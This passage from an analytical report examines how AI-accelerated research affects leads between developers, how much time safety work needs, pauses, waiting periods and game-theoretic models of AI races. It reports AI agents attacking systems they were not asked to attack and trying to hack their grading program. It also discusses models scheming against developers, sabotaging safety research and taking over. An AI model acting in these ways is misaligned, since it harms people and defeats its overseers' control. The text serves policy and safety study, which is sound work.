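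The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the analysis includes the unreleased models.

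METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the company thought this evidence could help other developers move faster. So outsiders can't check the main reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks too.

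If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates how much. Capability grows through both better methods and more training compute, so if only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving at perhaps two to three times the old rate. Under her square-root model, that requires the equivalent of four to nine times as much research labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster, so she raises her estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

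Other evidence points to a smaller effect. In a July note, METR (2026) considered how much more research Anthropic's staff could do if they produced eight times as much code. If coding had taken up half their time before AI, a standard economic model gives 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as much research, not counting any help with other tasks. By Cotra's reasoning, methods would then improve 1.7 times as fast. Overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast, if methods and training compute had contributed equally to it before.

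People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May survey by METR, respondents typically thought AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. This gap is a good reason to treat Anthropic's figure of twelve cautiously. It may measure how quickly people finish tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

Lifland and colleagues accept METR's central estimate and calculate that AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. This is close to the result of attributing 80% of a doubling to AI, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4% in their most aggressive forecast. At 1.7 times the old pace, a three-month lead covers progress that would once have taken about five months.

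They then forecast when AI could take over the research entirely. Their milestone is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They now expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from their full model, which assumes automation will keep speeding up progress, and the latest from extending the trend in how much staff say AI helps them.

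These forecasts are only partly independent, because several depend on data from Anthropic, and the METR report influenced Lifland and colleagues more than any other source. Models are improving quickly, so their failures in open-ended research don't rule out a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but no test has yet shown the ability that forecasters are predicting. There is much stronger evidence that AI can double the pace of research while people choose the direction than that it can run the research loop without them.

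### Whether a gradual takeoff can still produce a winner

Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that someone could pull far ahead even in a gradual takeoff, where the time others have to respond might seem to prevent it. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, his later reassessment, restates the argument and explains what was wrong with it. "DSA" stands for "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term.

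Kokotajlo thought that a country thirty years ahead of all others during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. If AI makes progress 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, or about four months if progress is 100 times faster. Technology companies already have leads of that length, so one that kept its discoveries secret for a few years might gain a decisive advantage even if nothing sudden happened.

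Spies and departing staff could destroy such a lead. Kokotajlo argued that they would have less effect than in the nineteenth century, when countries had decades to copy one another and a whole economy to copy from. An AI company could keep its ideas inside one organisation, and would need to do so for only a few years.

He mistook a lead in ideas for a lead in time. If a company has 300 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 a year, it is three years ahead. If its rivals start discovering 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas keep it ahead for less than four months. It would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

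Kokotajlo compares the developers to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If everyone keeps all their ideas secret, the distance between the cars grows but the time gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time gap shrinks a lot.

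Who benefits from AI research assistants matters for the same reason. Suppose a company is three months ahead when its newest model doubles the speed of its research. The table shows the capability gap six months later, measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| When the follower gets the same speed-up | Capability gap | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, because the leader sells the model or somebody steals it | 3 months of old progress | 1.5 months |
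| When it builds an equally good model itself | 6 months of old progress | 3 months |
| Never, for example because it lacks the chips | 9 months of old progress | 9 months |

In the last case, the lead in time grows by a month every month. Kokotajlo's original argument depended on this case, and he now thinks it would take unusually strong advantages to produce it. But he suggested that a decisive advantage would still be likely if one company did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

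The measured gaps don't match the last row of the table. If Anthropic had doubled its pace for a year while Chinese developers kept their old pace, China's lag would have grown by about twelve months. But in tests of public models, the entire lag is three to eight months, and OpenAI was level with Anthropic in late November. The followers may have sped up too, METR's estimate may be too high, or the gap may have grown among models that nobody outside the companies has tested.

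A leader could try to bring about the case in the last row by keeping its best models private, so that rivals can't use them for their own research. But it would give up the revenue from selling them, and a rival that sold its own models could use the income to buy more chips. The leader would also have to prevent theft. Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

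A follower with the same model still needs chips to run it. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their own models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do. Differences in computing power matter more as AI takes over research. In Cotra's model, a country with as many human researchers as its rival but a seventh of the chips does about 38% as much research, because human labour makes up for part of the shortage. Once AI does all the work, the number of researchers also depends on chips, and that country does only a seventh as much research, or 14%. A rival that has stolen the best model may therefore start level and still fall behind.

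## How much time safety takes, and how a lead can be spent on it

A leader that knows the size of its lead still can't tell whether the lead is long enough. That depends largely on the leader's safety time, S, which can only be estimated because nobody has yet made a superhuman AI system safe. Estimates range from a year or two to about a decade, so a company that is only a few months ahead has to decide when those months would do the most good.

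### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra time, extra computing power or loss of performance that comes from building an AI system safely instead of carelessly. Moonshot gave up some performance when it deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits. A company that has a second model check everything the first one does uses extra computing power every day. Inventing a method for finding hidden goals takes time, but a company has to do it only once.

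A tax on computing power causes delay if the company would otherwise have used that power to make its models more capable. Suppose a careless developer needs D months to reach some level of ability, and a careful one puts a share s of the same research resources into safety. If progress is proportional to what remains, the careful developer needs D/(1 − s) months, so

S = D × s/(1 − s)

With a year to go, a tax of 10% costs about six weeks, and a tax of 50% costs another year.

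The company could take the computing power from its customers instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, with a limit on how much service the customers may lose. If the chips come from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, so S doesn't grow. In the model, spending heavily on safety early in the takeoff reduces the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% at full speed to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%.

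Gan tested rules that also cut capability research, and the best one improved these results by less than one percentage point. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes the world to each dangerous level for longer. The model's starting probabilities are assumptions, and it limits how long any capability can be delayed, so we can't use it to judge whether a pause of many years would be worthwhile.

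None of this lets a developer predict s for a much more capable system. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on a proposed joint slowdown by the United States and China, describes current models as slightly misaligned but still easy to get useful work from. It gives several reasons this might change. More capable systems will act more independently and be better at scheming, which means secretly working against their developers. They will also have more options that their training never covered, and may extend what they learned in strange ways.

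If existing safety methods take more time as models improve, developers can measure the trend and plan for it. But if a method stops working, the tax (the extra time safety takes) jumps to however long it takes to invent a replacement, which developers can't predict from the trend. Tests on current models can't show which of these will happen. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* takes the optimistic position that workable methods will have taxes low enough for developers to use them. A commenter on that post adds that once AI can do alignment research at roughly human level, the results would probably help with other kinds of AI system.

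### From a year or two to a decade

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives one of the shorter estimates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. In his view, studying them would have taught researchers little about aligning more capable models.

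Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. In Amodei's main example, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program grading their work. He fears that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. If that is the deadline, one extra year would at least double the time left.

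The AI Futures Project thinks safety will take much longer. Lifland writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years. He and his colleagues do not think developers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. His colleague Thomas Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

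Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about the goal. Reducing a risk from 40% to 10% would be a large improvement, but 10% is not very small. Amodei could therefore be right about what two years would achieve even if Lifland is right that it would not be enough. They also seem to disagree about whether two years of AI-assisted research could solve the problem, which no experiment can settle yet.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the joint slowdown, has a more detailed schedule. Developers would pause in the mid-2030s, when their models were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those models to work on alignment. Astral Codex Ten says this work would take about ten years, but in the scenario people hand over important powers to AI around 2040, which would leave about five years.

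Even a leader with a signed agreement could not take unlimited time over safety, because the danger from hidden projects would grow. The AI Futures Project assumes that a country might secretly keep 1.5% of its chips out of the agreement, and calculates that these would need somewhat more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Better chips and methods would also make dangerous AI cheaper to train, until even small hidden projects could do it.

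A curve showing the chance of success for each length of lead spent on safety would be more useful than a single figure. Supporters of Plan A have said they are trying to draw one by surveying researchers they respect, and they expect large gains from going from no lead to years or decades. Researchers chosen this way may share the supporters' assumptions, but their answers would at least show how much they think each extra year would help.

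Estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, suggest roughly how the risk of AI taking over falls as the time for safety work grows. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he put the risk at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. His intermediate cases were plans in which the US government would secure one to three years, or a leading company might have two to nine months. In 2026 he estimated a risk of about 20% if Anthropic had a three-month lead, and thought it would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years that was used well.

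On these numbers, going from no effort to a willing developer with three months to work on safety helps far more than adding another ten years. But the estimates can't isolate the value of an extra month, because the scenarios differ in more than time. The 7% figure assumes cooperative governments as well as a long delay, and the 75% figure assumes that hardly anyone is trying. Greenblatt also made the estimates in different years. Like Amodei's and Lifland's, they are personal judgements.

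### When to spend a short lead

Greenblatt and Larsen have drafted what they describe as a very rough roadmap for a responsible company that is 1–12 months ahead and can't rely on an international agreement. It supplements *AI 2040*, the full scenario for Plan A. Even a one-month lead is large by current standards, since the top American companies are only weeks apart.

The company starts by preparing until AI has roughly tripled the speed of its research labour. Anthropic has already passed that point by Cotra's estimate, but not quite by METR's more cautious one from July.

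AI labour is then useful enough to change the pace of safety research, but the models are also capable enough that scheming is a serious concern. The company uses them for safety and security work while continuing to make them more capable. It can also use them to gain time, for example by developing technology that countries could use to check whether others are keeping to an agreement.

The company pauses once its models could take over both AI research and safety research if they were trustworthy. It stops increasing their general ability and concentrates on making them trustworthy and good at safety work. When it is satisfied that they are, it hands over to the AI systems, which then do virtually all the work of building their successors and make the strategic decisions. They might share their safety methods, stay ahead of competitors or find a way to stop them.

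The pause should take up most of the lead but not all of it. After the handoff, the AI systems still have to build more powerful successors safely while competitors catch up. If a company with a six-month lead paused for the full six months, its newly trusted systems would have to race competitors from the first day.

Greenblatt and Larsen want the company to pause this late because AI labour is most useful then. Suppose the company has five months to spend on safety research. If AI doubles the speed of that research, the company can do ten months' work at the old pace. If it waits until AI makes the research ten times faster, it can do fifty months' work in the same time. Waiting would also let researchers study systems closer to the ones they are worried about.

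The calculation works only if the company can safely reach the later point and trust what its models produce. A deceptive model could sabotage the research, and people might need months to check results that AI produced in days. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the limiting factor around the point where they would pause, which is one reason they wouldn't normally wait for even more capable models.

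They describe three situations in which an earlier pause might be better:

- The company can't keep its models under control all the way to the planned pause. Even then, they would usually accept some risk early on in order to save time for the last stage.
- The lead is so long that the company can pause early and still have enough time later. They think this is unlikely for a company only 1–12 months ahead.
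- Security is poor, and the rival advances mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods. Slowing the leader then slows the thief too, so an early pause costs little.

In the last case, suppose a share q of the rival's progress depends on the leader's. Each month that the leader slows down then costs it only 1 − q months of lead. The lead budget becomes

L ≥ (1 − q) × S + P

If half the rival's progress comes from the leader, six months of safety work uses up only three months of lead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about China, whose companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse methods to steal if American companies slowed down. But six months of safety work uses up the full six months of lead if the rival develops its own methods or can get them from another American company that has not slowed down.

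A company could also spend its entire lead and let others overtake it. It would stop making its models more capable, put all its resources into safety, and offer the results to whoever went on to build more powerful AI. Greenblatt and Larsen think this might turn out to be the right choice, but doubt that chief executives would agree to it. The company that overtook it might also fail to use the safety methods properly.

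They are not optimistic about the main plan either, and say its most likely outcome is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI. That is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's 20% for a three-month lead, and since Greenblatt contributed to both judgements, the discrepancy is a good reason not to rely heavily on either. They also expect companies to handle the timing badly, by increasing capability too quickly and then gradually losing control of the work as people become too slow to follow it, without ever deciding to hand off.

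### Matching a rival's spending

A leader with more chips than its rival could slow down without falling behind. It would use as much computing power for capabilities as the rival does, and the rest for safety or for serving customers. If neither side had better methods, both would advance at the same pace, and the leader would stay the same amount of time ahead while doing far more safety research.

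In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, not a research lead of a few months. If both countries gave the same share of their chips to capability research, America could cut its share by eight-ninths and still match the computing power China spends on that research.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a less drastic cut. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) calls for independent auditors to check how AI companies divide their computing power, and for a cap on the share that goes into capability research. In its example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed computing power goes to customers, so the company would have more to sell.

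They estimate that capping capability research at 15% of chips from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. With nine times as many chips as China, America would still use about twice as many for capability research under such a cap, if Chinese developers devoted 64% of theirs to it.

That comparison uses national totals. If three American companies split America's chips equally and China put all of its chips into one project, each American company would have three times as many chips as the Chinese project. Under a 15% cap, each company would spend only about 70% as much on capability research as the Chinese project. Parrack lists the possibility that China pools its computing power while America cannot as an objection to pacing. American companies could match a pooled project with a looser cap, but that would leave them less for safety.

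Greenblatt supports the idea of matching but doubts that it would add much time when time is most valuable. Once AI does all the research, progress could be so fast that even a large cut in computing power leaves little time. If the speed of research is proportional to computing power, cutting that power to a ninth stretches a month of progress to nine months, but a week of progress to only nine weeks. He also warns that weak security makes it hard for either side to keep a meaningful lead.

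### What waiting periods would buy

Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version. Lifland modelled both, on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate how long the wait would delay superintelligence.

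| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Lifland gives these figures as medians of wide distributions. Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

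The delays are modest because research continues during a wait. Gould and Bostock explain that the company keeps working with the best model it has already approved, which is only slightly behind the new one. But each wait slows research a little, and these losses add up, so a 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 60 days, and later milestones slip further than earlier ones.

A simple equation shows how the effect depends on the speed of progress. Let x(t) be the capability of the newest model at time t, and w the length of the wait. If research speed is proportional to the capability of the model in use, then

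dx/dt = r × x(t − w)

where r is the growth rate without a wait. When capability would otherwise double every six months, a 60-day wait stretches the doubling time to a little over seven months. When it would otherwise double every month, the same wait stretches the doubling time to about two months. The wait costs little at present and slows a very fast takeoff much more. Real waits might have less effect, because people and chips also contribute to research and do not get worse when the company uses an older model.

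Delaying training is much less effective. Lifland estimates that postponing one pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the six weeks and use them in the postponed run, so the model would be better than if the run had started on time. The delay also happens only once, while a waiting period applies to each new model.

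The forum user annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes delaying the use of a new model rather than its training. A developer would register each saved copy of the model with an auditor, then use that copy only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, while training continued. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some faults, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to find. This would give safety researchers time with the new model itself, whereas a training delay would leave them with only its predecessors.

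In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find that a cap on computing power slows research immediately, while a waiting period slows it more in the long run. They would ideally use both. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer wait, with only models at least nine months old allowed to help with AI research. In the equation above, that would lengthen a doubling time of six months to nearly eleven.

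Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and neither of the modelled waits is nearly that long. The cap would provide about a year if the estimate is right, but Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too little to prevent a takeover. They would use the year to put a more lasting policy in place.

All these delay estimates depend on a forecast of how fast AI would improve without the delay. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum user ronbodkin (2026) changed one assumption in a model derived from the AI Futures Project's model. The new assumption is that AI is slow to learn whether a better test score reflects real value, because this is hard to measure and therefore hard to train. The change moved the forecast date when AI could do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month difference is four times the longest delay that Lifland's modelling gives for a 60–90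 day wait.

The leader's position need not change if every company has to wait, but a leader that waits alone loses some of its lead. If Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait throughout takeoff and Google does not, the resulting delay of two to four weeks would use up between a third and two-thirds of the six weeks that separated them in October.

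## How rivalry eats into the time for safety

Even a developer with enough lead time for safety work may not use it that way, because each month it waits gives a rival another month to catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that racing also diverts time and resources from safety research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety.

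Most work on this problem uses game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own, though the result can still be bad for everyone. These models show how much danger a self-interested developer would accept and which assumptions that answer depends on, but they can't forecast what a particular company will do.

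### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later work often starts from. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which ends the race. The AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

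A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. Or it can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. The follower holds back as long as

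(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%, though neither team's technology has changed.

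Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so we can express the gap between teams in months. If full precautions would delay a team by ten months, a gap of 0.2 is a two-month lead. At an enmity of 1, the leader spends its whole two-month lead on safety. At an enmity of 0.4, it can spend five months on safety with the same lead. The follower could still win by spending slightly less than three months on its own precautions, but its chance of success would then be below 30%, and it values a 50% chance that the leader succeeds as highly as a 30% chance of its own success.

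This is the safest result the model allows. If the leader overestimates the follower's hostility and wrongly expects it to be reckless, it will cut its precautions further than it needs to and waste time it could have spent on safety. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety could then end up anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. The table applies their formulas to a maximum of 2, where the most capable team possible could keep all its precautions and still beat many rivals.

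| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. The effect reverses when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

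In this model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They can't tell whether a small cut in precautions would win the race, whereas a leader that sees a rival close behind knows exactly how far it must cut precautions to stay ahead. Disaster is usually more likely when teams know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own, but there are exceptions. With two teams, and with enmity and maximum capability both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when both teams know both capabilities.

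### Whether it helps to see what rivals are doing

The teams in that model choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time, and openness then looks much better. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

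One possible equilibrium is for both firms to race forever. Another is pacing, in which the leading firm moves a certain distance ahead of safety knowledge, then stops until either that knowledge or its rival catches up. The only equilibrium is racing when the risk of disaster is low and pacing when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either is possible.

Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. If the yearly risk of disaster is constant once capability passes safety knowledge, both firms do better pacing together than racing together when that risk exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of full-speed progress. For example, suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by about 30% and lowers its rival's by about 20%, and safety knowledge advances at half speed.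 Racing together then adds about 10% a year to each firm's profit and pacing together adds about 5%, so pacing is better for both if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 5% a year.

A firm that can hide its progress is harder to hold to this arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms whose new capabilities stay secret until release, and find that a longer delay makes cheating more attractive, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In their model, information is useful because it lets firms respond. If a laboratory learns too late to respond that its rival has sped up, its position is closer to the one Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which the knowledge mainly leads it to cut corners.

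### When both countries would rather slow down

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

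The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. So each country prefers the baseline pace, as long as its rival also keeps to it, if

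c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so that accelerating alone gains a country 16 before c is subtracted. If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both then accelerate and get 50 each, instead of the 60 each they would get by staying cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the paper's title. If c is 20, neither country wants to break a mutual slowdown, because it would get 56 instead of 60. But a country that expects the other to accelerate anyway gets 40 by accelerating too and only 24 by holding back. Mutual caution and mutual racing are then both stable, and the countries have to trust each other to reach the better outcome.

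A country whose rival accelerates will accelerate too, however large c is. Once one country accelerates, both face the full harm, so the other would only give up its chance of winning by holding back. This result assumes that two reckless projects are no more dangerous than one, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that dropping this assumption would change the game.

In a second version, the countries choose a pace and keep to it for many rounds, and AGI arrives with probability q in each round. Until then, they earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Mutual caution is stable if each round of it earns enough more than accelerating alone would:

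extra return from caution > q/(1 − q) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]

When c is 10, accelerating alone still yields a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the payoff from caution has to be about 0.7 higher per round. If the chance is 50%, the payoff has to be 6 higher, which is nine times the increase needed at 10%. An agreement that is stable while AGI is far away could therefore fail as AGI gets closer.

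Countries could remain cautious even if each would gain more by racing ahead alone, provided that AGI is far enough away and each would punish a breach by accelerating permanently. Mutual caution would then only have to benefit them more than mutual acceleration in the period before AGI arrives. The countries would still need a way to detect a breach.

### Why believing oneself safer is a reason to rush

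Once a country in RAND's model expects its rival to accelerate, the size of the catastrophe no longer affects its choice. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes this the centre of a model in which two players decide when to deploy AGI. It uses the following quantities:

- V is the value of AGI to whoever deploys it first.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
- D is the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe.
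- π_self is the chance that a player's own system is aligned, as that player sees it.
- π_rival is the chance, in the same player's view, that the rival's system is aligned.

If the winner takes everything, a player who moves first expects π_self·V − (1 − π_self)D − I. If the rival moves first, the player gets none of the prize but still suffers any catastrophe, so it expects −(1 − π_rival)D. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain from moving first:

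π_self·V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

If the player thinks both systems are equally safe, the last term is zero and D has no effect. Tan calls this the cancellation effect and contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive. If the player thinks its own system is safer, the last term is positive. Tan calls this term the saviour premium because it is the benefit the player sees in protecting everyone from the rival's system.

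Suppose V is 100, I is 60 and D is 500, and a developer thinks its own system and its rival's each have a 50% chance of being aligned. The gain from moving first is 50 − 60 + 0 = −10, so the developer would rather not rush. Now suppose it hears something that lowers its estimate for the rival to 40%. The gain becomes 50 − 60 + 50 = 40, so the developer rushes. If D were 1,000, the gain would be 90, so a greater fear of catastrophe gives this developer a stronger reason to rush.

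With these numbers, the developer still expects to lose 260 by deploying, and it deploys only because it expects to lose 300 if the rival goes first. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a player deploys even though it expects a loss. This range runs from 120 to 620 when the developer thinks both systems are equally safe. Here it starts at 20 instead, because the developer thinks its rival's system is less safe.

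The premium can also use up the safety advantage that justifies it. Suppose the developer in the example with D at 500 has to skip some tests to get in first, which lowers π_self. Moving first remains worthwhile until π_self falls to about 43%, so the developer could give up two-thirds of its ten-point safety advantage and still believe that hurrying protected the world.

Both sides can reason this way, even though at most one of them can be safer than the other. Tan points to Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified building advanced AI partly by arguing that it needs to be in better hands. Making the same argument doesn't show that they are wrong about their rivals.

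The argument is weaker than it looks because it compares moving first only with letting the rival move first, and leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. In the example, neither side loses anything if both wait, which is far better than losing 260. Tan defends the omission by saying that the race has already begun, so each side should assume the other will accelerate. That may be true of two developers who are almost ready to deploy, but it is less convincing when the rival is a year behind and there is time to negotiate.

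The formula also treats the rival's safety as fixed. Tan assumes that more time for research makes a system safer, so a rival that deploys later may have used the extra time to make its system safer. If the developer thinks the rival's system would by then have a 60% chance of being aligned, the gain from moving first is 50 − 60 − 50 = −60, and by the same formula a worried developer should let the rival go first.

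The pressure comes from the winner taking everything, so sharing the prize reduces it. Under Tan's formula, giving the follower about 45% of the prize in the first example would make private developers as cautious as a planner who cared about both of them. Making the leader post collateral would also help, but Tan calculates that the collateral would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe and accepts that nobody could pay that much.

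### When one side would hold back alone

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that fear of catastrophe can make a country hold back, even if its rival doesn't. In their model, unlike RAND's, the chance of catastrophe depends on who wins. If the careful country wins, its system is safe and the race is over. A careful leader can therefore prevent catastrophe, provided it still has a good chance of winning.

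Two countries each choose whether to race or pause. If a country races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, while pausing carries no such risk. The gap Δ is how far ahead the leader is. W is the winner's advantage over the loser, from 0 when both do equally well to 1 when the loser gets nothing. C is the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. σ is uncertainty, and a higher σ makes the better-placed country less sure of winning. If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant.

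A country pauses if C is above a threshold that depends on what its rival does. With s as the safety level of a racing country, here 0.85, and B = (1 − s)/σ as the boost from racing, the thresholds are:

- if the rival pauses: C > W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1
- if the rival races: C > sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The table gives the thresholds when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1.

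| | Level countries | Leader with a gap of 0.2 | Follower with a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the rival pauses, when C is above | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Pauses even if the rival races, when C is above | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

A lead can make the leader more willing to pause and its rival less willing. For the countries separated by a gap of 0.2, if losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good (C is 2), the leader pauses whatever the follower does, but the follower races because it hopes to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. If C is 5, the follower also prefers to pause, because it expects the leader to. Two level countries with the same C would face RAND's trust problem, where each would pause only if it expected the other to.

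Lower stakes help both. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the follower's threshold for joining a pause falls from 3.6 to 2.2. In a 2025 critique of racing, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. More uncertainty also helps, because a sprint is less likely to settle the race. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for countries that are level, from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 2.2.

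Roussel and colleagues base their assumed 15% risk from racing on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk were only 5%, evenly matched countries would need a C of about 2.9 instead of 1.6 to prefer a joint pause. Governments act on the risk they perceive, so two countries with different estimates could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

A country that "pauses" in this model can still win the race, so pausing means developing superintelligence as safely as possible rather than stopping. The race also ends with the first superintelligence, so a careful winner is in no danger from a careless country that finishes later. Roussel and colleagues list this among the model's limitations. If the winner couldn't stop or withstand later systems, the leader would have much less reason to hold back alone.

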